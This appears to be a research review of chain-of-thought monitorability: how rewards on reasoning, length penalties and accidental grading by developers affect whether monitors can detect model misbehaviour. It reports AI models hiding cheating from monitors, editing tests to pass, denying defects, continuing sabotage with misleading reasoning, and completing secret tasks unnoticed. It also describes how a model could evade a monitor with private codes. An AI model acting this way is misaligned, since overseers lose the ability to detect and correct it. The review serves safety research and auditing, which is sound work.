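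In one of the team's two test environments, the model has to keep track of coin flips. For example, a coin starts heads up, and ten people each turn it over or leave it alone. A model can work out which side ends up on top by writing down the coin's state after each person's turn. The table classifies three possible rewards for this task.

| Reward on the reasoning | Effect on a model that writes out every state | Class |
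|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the words "heads" and "tails" | It loses reward for every state it writes | In conflict |
| Reward for writing in capital letters | It can write the same states in capitals and lose nothing | Orthogonal |
| Reward for giving the state after each person | It earns the full reward as it is | Aligned |

The other environment is a coding task involving a backdoor, a hidden way past a program's security. If the output reward favours code with a backdoor, the model has to plan one, so a penalty for mentioning it conflicts with that reward.

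The same text reward can change class when the output reward changes. If a model can't cheat on a set of tests, its best strategy is honest work, and a penalty for planning to cheat doesn't lower its reward for reasoning openly. OpenAI's agent could pass by editing the tests, so the penalty conflicted with its output reward. Rewards that compare stated confidence with the outcome don't conflict with a reward for right answers, because a model can earn both by being candid.

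Kaufmann and colleagues found that training with conflicting rewards reduced monitorability, and that models had difficulty optimizing such rewards. Invented numbers for the coin task illustrate a possible reason for the difficulty. If a right answer earns 1 point and reasoning that never names the coin's state earns another 0.5, then tracking the coin openly earns 1 point. Guessing without naming the state also earns 1 point on average, because half the guesses are right. Tracking the coin without naming its state earns 1.5, but training can reinforce that strategy only after the model has produced it by chance. The model will never do so if the task is too long for it to do internally and it finds no substitute for the forbidden words.

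This difficulty gives developers some protection and a warning sign, since a reward that fails to rise may conflict with another. The protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Length penalties

Whether a length penalty is in conflict or orthogonal depends on how much text the computation needs and where the penalty begins. In the coin task, open reasoning needs a few words for every person. If ten states take 60 words and the penalty starts at 30, the model has to skip states or combine them, so the penalty is in conflict. If the penalty starts at 100, it has no effect on open reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues penalised length above a fixed threshold and found that monitorability fell, as they had predicted.

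MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, had found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter would presumably have counted very few words. A monitor that reads Chinese could still follow the reasoning.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition maths with three kinds of length pressure. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit, so it only affects those that would have exceeded it. L1 gives a target length in the prompt and penalises any departure from it. A group length penalty favours correct responses that are shorter than the model's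 other attempts at the same problem.

They then planted cues in other kinds of questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a cue had changed the answer. Their score, taken from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies a measure of recall by a measure of how often the monitor correctly raises no alarm, so 1 is perfect. When the cue was information about the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When the cue was a remark such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" in a medical question, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, under which every model lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, dropped from 0.87 to 0.62.

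The heavily shortened reasoning failed in two ways. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue but presented it as confirmation of a clinical argument in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A search for the word "colleagues" would still have found these responses.

These results fit the framework reasonably well. A model needs only one sentence to admit that a user's opinion swayed it, so it can do so even under a tight limit, whereas a long series of coin flips needs text for each step. But the results don't test the framework directly, because the maths training contained no planted cues and so nothing rewarded the models for hiding them. The researchers measured how a habit of brevity carried over to other tasks.

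Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by asking other models to predict how the trained model would answer a similar question, with and without its reasoning on the original one:

faithfulness = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the reasoning has closed 30% of the gap. This measure fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which no explanation could have made up for. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with an L1 target of 1,000 tokens, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, so the two decoupled even though no reasoning was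 hidden. Faithfulness on those questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Shortening doesn't have to do this. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1%.

### What the designer has to know

Developers can classify a reward this way only if the reasoning starts out transparent. OpenAI argues that we can expect this of ungraded reasoning because training teaches a model that its chain of thought is a private space where nothing it thinks will be punished, and because training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. The second reason applies only to what the model needs to write down. If a fact affects the answer without any written working, the model can leave it out from the start, and an orthogonal reward would not change that.

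In one of Yan and Hewitt's tasks, for example, a model scored two responses to the same request, one written by Gemini and one by Claude, that people had liked equally. The flawed reward favoured Gemini's response. The trained models showed this bias in at least 93% of cases, but their reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response, and a stronger monitor caught no more of the bias than a weak one. No reward applied to the reasoning, so there was no conflict under the framework.

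Developers also have to know what the output reward actually favours. Suppose that judge's developer thinks the reward favours fairness, when it really favours Gemini, and adds a penalty for reasoning that mentions who wrote each response. The penalty would seem harmless to the developer, but it is in conflict with the output reward and would discourage the only text that could reveal the bias. Developers are most likely to misclassify a penalty where monitoring matters most, because they would normally fix a flaw in the reward if they knew about it.

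Yan and Hewitt's method, which infers a description of the reward from scored outputs, could help here. For the judge task, it produced a description of the reward as favouring Gemini's response "regardless of response quality". A developer could use a description like that, instead of the intended goal, to classify a planned text reward.

A developer may not recognise the computation even when the text contains it. Yan and Hewitt took reasoning from models trained to exceed a word limit and had untrained models write answers from it. The untrained models broke the limit about as often as they did when given reasoning that openly stated the aim of writing too much. The less open reasoning listed many topics to cover, which was enough to make the answer long. A penalty on mentioning the word limit would not have applied to that list.

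The framework is also limited because it classifies only rewards on reasoning, and a penalty on the output can spill over into the reasoning. Developers would need to check output penalties for conflicts as well.

### Gains from training on right answers

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative when nobody rewards the reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths, code, science and instruction following with requirements that a program can check, separately and together. They rewarded only the correctness and format of the answer. To test monitorability, they mostly planted hints in test questions. They scored it from 0 to 1 by multiplying a monitor's recall by the rate at which it correctly raised no alarm. The table averages the changes over both models.

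| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The figures probably exaggerate how much of the gain comes early. The first column uses the best result from several points in training, so chance fluctuations raise it, and the second column measures progress from that peak. Still, OpenAI also saw an early rise in its two frontier runs.

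The training data strongly affected monitorability. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made its reasoning less monitorable on code. Adding a stage of instruction-following training after the other subjects raised the best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model, though the extra stage also meant more training. Skill at following instructions didn't predict monitorability in models that hadn't trained on instruction-following data, and gains in general ability didn't reliably come with gains in monitorability.

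Xiong and colleagues also tried to explain why some versions of the models were more monitorable than others. The more monitorable versions tended to give less varied responses and to attend more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. When answering, they attended less to their reasoning. This calls for caution because the tests put the hint in the prompt, so a model that quotes its prompt more often will mention more hints, whether or not its answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers therefore also changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results of this test mostly agreed with the main score for Qwen3-4B, but for the smaller model the agreement varied by subject.

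They also varied the maximum response length during maths training of the smaller model. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, so reasoning was more informative under the tighter limit. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but that result comes from varying how long a model reasons when answering, not the limit during training. Problem difficulty mattered more than the length limit. Monitorability was 0.21 after training on problems that the model usually failed and 0.39 after training on easy ones, perhaps because the model so rarely earned a reward on the hard problems that training hardly shaped its reasoning.

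### Rewards for disclosure

If an aligned reward improves monitorability, developers could reward a model for reasoning that leads a monitor to the right conclusion. MacDermott and colleagues tried this, but Anwar and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent. They suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives a model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

Fu, Li and colleagues had more success in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) by rewarding a model for disclosing the influence of something added to the prompt, such as a tentative answer or an incentive to deceive. A judge model assessed whether the final answer matched the outcome the addition encouraged. In a separate call, the same model assessed whether the reasoning cited the addition as a reason and committed to that outcome.

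| | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the encouraged outcome | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

Under this reward, monitorability scores rose for all three trained models, with every monitor. The largest gain was for Mistral Small 3.2, from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100. In one test, a product manager had to market an app that collected users' data. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive anyone to get downloads, then promoted the app as private anyway. After training, it gave the pressure for downloads as its reason.

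The reward gives 4 points for openly planned deception and 0 for an honest answer, so a model can raise its score by becoming easier to sway. That may be acceptable in an experiment on disclosure, but a developer would need another reward to discourage deception. Fu and colleagues also didn't test whether the trained models would still disclose their reasons when told to conceal them.

Their analysis of the score is useful beyond their own experiment. A model sometimes gives the suggested answer when it would have done so anyway, and the usual score adjusts for this by dividing the monitor's recall by the share of those answers that the addition must have caused. Suppose a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 40% to 50%. It must have caused at least a fifth of the answers. If the monitor flags a fifth of them, the adjusted recall is 100%. But the monitor could have flagged only answers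 that the model would have given without the hint, in which case its recall on the ones that the hint caused would be zero. Fu and colleagues therefore report a lower bound as well:

(recall + share − 1) / share, or 0 if that is negative

where the share is the fifth in this example. On the lower bound, scores rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, monitor and training method, which also included training on examples and on feedback from another copy of the model. One of Qwen3.5-4B's task scores rose by 12 points on the usual measure and fell by 6 on the lower bound.

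### The mutual-information objective

Anwar and colleagues' second paper trains a model to maximise I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning Z gives about the output O to someone who already knows the prompt X. This objective doesn't require them to choose what the reasoning should disclose. The reward, taken from their first paper, is the log of an output's probability given its own reasoning, minus the log of its average probability across all the reasoning sampled for the prompt, adjusted for length.

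Suppose a model writes two pieces of reasoning, one describing a general program and the other a lookup table of expected answers. If the general program has a probability of 0.8 after the first piece and 0.2 after the second, the average is 0.5, and the first piece's reward before the length adjustment is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If both pieces are so vague that the program has a probability of 0.5 after either, the reward is zero.

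The full method adds two things to this information reward, which changes only the reasoning. It treats all scores in the top quarter as equal, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how far the output, and only the output, can drift from what the original model would have written after the same reasoning.

The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. They had trained one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason briefly, which cut its median reasoning on hard science questions from 681 tokens to 230 and its average score for coverage and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new objective recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the token reduction. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%. A plain reward for longer reasoning was competitive in this case, so much of the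 recovery may have come from the extra words.

That explanation fails for the small Python model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. The table compares the full method with versions missing one part, and with a reward for length alone.

| Training | Cheating | Correct programs | Monitor's recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
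| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No limit on output drift | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| No focus on the least informative reasoning | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Without the limit on drift, cheating fell furthest and recall was highest. But cheating and correct programs together made up only 31% of the attempts, so about 69% must have failed even the visible tests. Cheating declined largely because the model stopped writing working code. With the full method, about a quarter of attempts failed the visible tests.

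The third model was the version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned, from documents about monitoring, to deny product defects and disguise its reasons. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations about defective products, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. By these figures, undetected denials fell from about 336 to 17 per 1,000 conversations. A reward for length also reduced denials, but mostly because the model refused to answer.

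The method also helped models that nobody had degraded. After training on three sets of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote slightly shorter reasoning, and monitors that read part of it predicted more accurately whether the reply would be safe. On one set, a monitor's balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe replies equally, rose from 64% to 75%. The model had become less likely to write a plan to comply with a request and then not carry it out. There was weaker evidence that answers depended more on the reasoning. On a set of ethical questions, the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error.

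### Ways to game the objective

Copying the answer into the reasoning doesn't explain the gains in monitorability so far. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they detected and had monitors read what was left, monitorability hardly changed. Stronger optimization could still lead to more copying.

A private code would be harder to notice. The model could learn to write "check the edge cases" before every cheat and "consider the edge cases" before every honest solution. A monitor reading the reasoning couldn't tell which programs were cheats, even though the phrases would predict them perfectly. The limit on drift is meant to prevent this. The original model wouldn't cheat after the first phrase and write an honest program after the second, so giving the phrases new meanings would use up the permitted change. The limit discourages new codes but doesn't rule them out, and it does nothing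 to prevent the use of a code that the original model can already interpret.

The objective can also reward true but useless detail. Anwar and colleagues showed in their first paper that the information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

where Y is the property that the monitor wants to predict. A model could increase the second part by announcing its variable names and never mention the cheat. Fu and colleagues raise the same objection. Informative reasoning is necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee it, which is why the gains on tests of cheating and denial matter more than a rise in the objective itself.

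Training for informative reasoning might also make a model better at following instructions about its own reasoning (CoT controllability), which would make concealment easier. The researchers tested this on the model trained for brevity. After adjusting for length, it followed such instructions 6.1% of the time before the repair and 6.0% or 7.0% after, depending on how much drift they allowed. The original model's rate was 3.2%, so the earlier training for brevity seems to have increased controllability more than the repair did.

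They haven't established whether the gains would last through further training on ordinary rewards, or hold up when a model actively tries to evade its monitor. A developer could avoid the first problem by adding this training as the final stage, but only until the next round of reinforcement learning.

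## Reasoning graded by accident in released models

By January 2026, OpenAI's advice to leave reasoning ungraded had become an industry norm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tells developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on monitorability: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" It argues that monitoring fails if a model's written thoughts diverge from its actions. For the same reason, it declined to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because publishing it would give them an incentive to clean it up.

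The norm allows exceptions. The brief mentions process supervision, which rewards a model for individual steps in its reasoning and might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. The brief also assumes that developers know when they are training on reasoning. None of its four recommendations is to check for this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that they were training on reasoning by mistake.

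It is easy to grade reasoning by accident, because the code around the grader has to remove the reasoning before each response is scored. If the code leaves it in, the reasoning can affect the reward. The size of the effect depends on the grader. A program that compares a final number with the right answer gives the same reward whatever the reasoning says, while a preference model might give a higher score to a response whose reasoning sounds conscientious. The share of training episodes in which reasoning reached the grader is therefore an upper limit on the share in which it changed the reward.

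### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic put some pressure on its models' reasoning before it had a firm rule against this. In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that its training had probably discouraged Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another about the practice, which became clear only when METR asked about it while reviewing the report. Anthropic moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

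Training pressure on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning may therefore explain some of its failures to mention hints in Chen and colleagues' test, so the result is weak evidence of what training on outcomes alone would produce.

Later exposures were technical errors. One affected fewer than 0.01% of samples in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

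In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available to a small group of customers, disclosed a larger error. In about 8% of RL episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning, and in some cases that code included preference models. The error occurred only in office tasks, tasks the model performed through a computer's graphical interface, and a few science and maths environments. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the update gives no percentages for them.

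Anthropic published new estimates in August 2026, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They are lower bounds.

| Model | RL episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic admitted that it had thought almost all the sources of exposure were gone, but then found more. Webull reported that new controls are meant to bring the exposed share below 0.1%. That target is still ten times the share in the small Opus 4.6 error, which Redwood thinks could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour because it came so late in training.

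### OpenAI's graders

Redwood criticised Anthropic's errors and praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect training on reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had been given the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of episodes.

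OpenAI investigated and concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence. OpenAI found no measurable difference between graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning, and it found that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the monitorability score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

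The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. That figure is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. The reviewer also tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of the post and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But in several places OpenAI still says that something is fine without sharing the evidence, so readers have to take those claims on trust. The reviewer thought the post would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of choosing its results to reassure people.

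### Effects too rare to measure

To show what OpenAI's evidence could miss, Redwood describes a hypothetical case. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader lowered the reward in those episodes and no others. As a share of all episodes, that is

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review misprints the result as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high and would be right if 1% of the graded episodes mentioned such a goal.) Over the course of training, the model could learn to leave the goal out of its reasoning and change nothing else.

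The comparison of graders would probably not detect this. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood thinks the change of prompt alone could plausibly alter 3% of scores, which would be 300 disagreements in a sample of 10,000 episodes. Chance would often move that number up or down by about 17, and the hypothetical penalty would add only 10. The monitorability score would not reveal the penalty either, because the model's reasoning would be the same as before in every other respect.

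Those 10 episodes could still matter more to training than the other 300, because the penalty would push in the same direction every time. A slightly different prompt presumably raises some scores and lowers others for reasons unrelated to the model's goals, so its effects on any mention of those goals would mostly cancel out over many episodes.

Whether the push would be strong enough depends partly on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure, or up to 150 million if it changed 0.1%. In the 0.1% case, with a made-up average of 10,000 tokens per episode, the model would have received about 15,000 penalties for mentioning its goal.

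Redwood argues that a frontier run scaled down to 1.5e-4 of its size could still involve more RL than almost all research on how quickly training damages monitorability. When the multiplication is corrected, the hypothetical case involves a tenth as much training, so the comparison is less certain. But 15,000 penalties that all discourage the same kind of admission could still be enough to suppress it.

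Scaling down in this way assumes that weak pressure over many episodes has the same effect as strong pressure over few. If the reasoning moves the reward by a ten-thousandth of its usual variation, a million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which nothing else affected the reward. The theory of simple RL algorithms predicts this when each update is small. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it but suspected that frontier developers know much more. To help outsiders estimate the pressure, Redwood suggests that OpenAI publish

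average difference in reward with and without access to the reasoning / standard deviation of the reward

with several prompts for each kind of grader, so that the wording of any one prompt matters less.

OpenAI's best reply is a set of experiments in which it applied training pressure to reasoning and checked whether particular properties changed, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The properties mostly did not change, and all but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model did. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties tested. But almost any piece of reasoning can sound more or less confident, so almost every sample can put pressure on confidence. If only one sample in 1,000 contains an admission, the same number of samples puts far less pressure on admissions, and the experiments don't show how sensitive a model is to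 that smaller amount. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare admissions of bad intentions.

Even if the hypothetical case were real, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would still have to reason about how to carry them out. But developers would no longer see stray remarks about wanting power, which could prompt them to investigate before anything happened. OpenAI would also have had a fair chance of noticing such remarks if they occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, since its staff and automated monitors read reasoning during training. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered the case unlikely but couldn't share why.

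### Signs of harm in Anthropic's models

Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gave some cause for concern. In this test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When reasoning at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. On a second, private test of the same kind, Mythos Preview did about as well as its predecessor.

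According to thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic believed by August that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

At least one earlier result suggests that Mythos Preview's reasoning was less faithful than that of other models. Anthropic started models partway through a task in which they had already taken small steps to compromise research. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the later of two versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. When the models continued, their reasoning disagreed with their output in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6.

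Mythos Preview's estimated exposure was about 25 times that of Opus 4.6, so we would expect these results if exposure causes concealment. We would also expect them if more capable models are better at concealment, because Mythos Preview was a much larger advance on Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's previous releases had been on their predecessors. Opus 4 is another reason for caution. Anthropic's training had discouraged it from revealing harmful information, yet when it reasoned before acting in SHADE-Arena, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning its secret task.

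Comparing tasks within one model would avoid the problem of models differing in ability. A reader of Redwood's post about Anthropic wondered whether Mythos Preview controls its reasoning differently on office work, which the error affected, than on software engineering, which it didn't. A clear difference would be good evidence of harm. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against harm, because Mitrani and colleagues have shown that concealment can transfer to tasks outside the training. The most direct test is to repeat the training without the exposure, much as Google did on a small scale for its Gemini 4 Argon report, but this is expensive for a frontier model.

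The damage to Anthropic's safety case was limited because it didn't depend on the model's written reasoning being complete. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model reveals everything that influences it. The company relies on a weaker claim, that Mythos Preview can't carry out a long series of dependent steps without writing them down legibly. To test this, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well. The model therefore wasn't hiding useful information in its exact wording, at least in maths, but the test can't detect what the model left out.

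### Inherited habits

Redwood thinks other effects of training could easily matter more than these accidents. For example, companies often begin training a new model on text that earlier models wrote, so the new model may pick up their habits. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning screened some of these transcripts, which also selects for how the reasoning looks.

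A habit of discretion could therefore outlast the reward that produced it by several generations of models. Developers would also have trouble tracing the habit, since nothing in the new model's rewards would explain it. thezvi expects the exposures to make reasoning less reliable in all of Anthropic's future models, even if the company has fixed every error. A reader of Redwood's review suggested that even transcripts from a perfectly candid model might do harm, by teaching the new model that its reasoning should look presentable. The reader was unsure how much this matters.

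The other effect is spillover from rewards on answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this spillover has shaped Anthropic's models more than the accidents have. Greenblatt argues that these models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, and sometimes think in the answer, where ordinary rewards apply. Greenblatt guesses that they write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. On this view, the pressure mostly makes models less likely to write down thoughts when they don't need to, and does little to help them solve hard problems without written reasoning.

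For these reasons, Redwood's review warns campaigners and company staff not to focus too much on preventing direct training on reasoning. A company could prevent all such training and still end up with models whose reasoning is hard to monitor.

### Audits for accidental grading

Auditors can easily look for direct exposure by reading the exact text that the grader receives in a random sample of episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a sample of 100 has about a 99.98% chance of including at least one. At 1.5%, the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance is about 78%. It falls to 18% at 0.2% and 1% at 0.01%. Auditors also have to know what to look for, and Redwood suspects that poor communication about this may have been part of Anthropic's problem.

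Redwood also proposes an audit that a program can run on a large scale:

1. Take a random episode from training.
2. Change the reasoning and leave everything else as it was, including the actions and the final answer.
3. Calculate the reward for both versions and compare them.

If the reward code doesn't have access to the reasoning, the two versions should get the same reward. Language model graders may score the same text differently each time, so the auditor has to score each version repeatedly. For example, if a grader's scores for one text have a standard deviation of 1 point, scoring each version 100 times gives a difference in averages with a standard error of about 0.14 points, which is small enough to clearly detect an effect of half a point.

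Auditors could also add a remark about a power-seeking goal to the reasoning in every episode they test. This would get around the rarity that limits OpenAI's evidence, where a model mentions such a goal in one episode in 1,000. If the reward falls, the grader penalises the admission. The choice of text matters because a harmless rewording might not change the reward even when the grader can see the reasoning. Reading the grader's input therefore remains a useful second check.

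Exposure usually comes from a particular environment's code, so it would make sense to test every environment at least once. A random sample of episodes could easily miss an environment that supplies only 0.01% of the training. Redwood points out that a company may not have a representative set of environments before it trains its first production model, but it could still catch the fault before training the next one. Redwood also recommends extra checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

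Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. It speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this fault. Neither kind of audit would detect inherited habits or spillover, because both can occur even when the reward code never receives the reasoning.

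## The loss of visible reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in how well a monitor can judge the model's behaviour from its chain of thought, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that significant pressure from grading the reasoning did not cause the drop. As in the company's 2025 experiment with coding agents, written reasoning is the proxy for misbehaviour, but here no penalty explains the change, and its cause is disputed.

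### Three kinds of test and one score

OpenAI compared the models using tests it had introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. Researchers check the monitor's answer against a label from a separate grader.

Intervention tests change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. Process tests use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests concern a property of the output that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests.

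The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the monitor's recall, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor scores 0 if it flags nothing or if it flags everything, even though flagging everything gives it perfect recall. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it can make a monitor look more practical than it is. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of tasks with misbehaviour and correctly passes 90% of those without, for a score of 0.81. If a model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 tasks, the monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 9,990 tasks without misbehaviour, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct.

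In intervention tests, a hint may also seem to have changed an answer when the model's answers simply vary by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets, along with a new "cross-fit" filter for cases where noise dominates. Cross-fitting generally means choosing cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another, so that the same luck can't both qualify a case and raise its score. OpenAI used this filter for Astra.

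The tests somewhat reassured OpenAI in December 2025, because scores had barely changed over two frontier reinforcement learning runs. Those results were for earlier models, and Astra did worse on the same tests nine months later.

### Controllability in March 2026

Most of these tests show how much a model's reasoning reveals when nobody has asked it to hide anything. Researchers measure a model's CoT controllability to learn whether it could hide something. OpenAI's test, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lower-case letters or adding a given word to every sentence.

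The instructions are harmless, so low scores are reassuring only by analogy: a model that can't keep its reasoning in lower case may also be unable to keep a plan out of its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for frontier models. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

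OpenAI reported that larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability, but that scores fell when models reasoned for longer or had more post-training. The controllability of one open model fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point.

Within weeks, METR (2026) found evidence that the low scores weren't a fixed limit. It fine-tuned open reasoning models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions from another test, ReasonIF. The models improved meaningfully on ReasonIF and on CoT-Control, whose instructions weren't in the training examples.

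Low controllability doesn't protect reasoning from training either. OpenAI's penalised coding agent stopped mentioning its cheating because leaving it out scored better, which didn't require an ability to follow instructions about its reasoning. Controllability is more useful for judging what a model could do after training, on its own initiative or at a user's request.

### Lower scores, mostly from shorter reasoning

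For the Astra comparison, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI varied what it could see. The prompt was always visible.

| Monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap in the reasoning-only scores comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning than Sol. Astra leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

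OpenAI also compared pieces of reasoning of equal length. With longer reasoning, the gap largely disappeared in SHADE-Arena, in a set of impossible coding tasks, and in health questions with missing evidence. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in health questions involving a patient's opinion. In these two, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the change.

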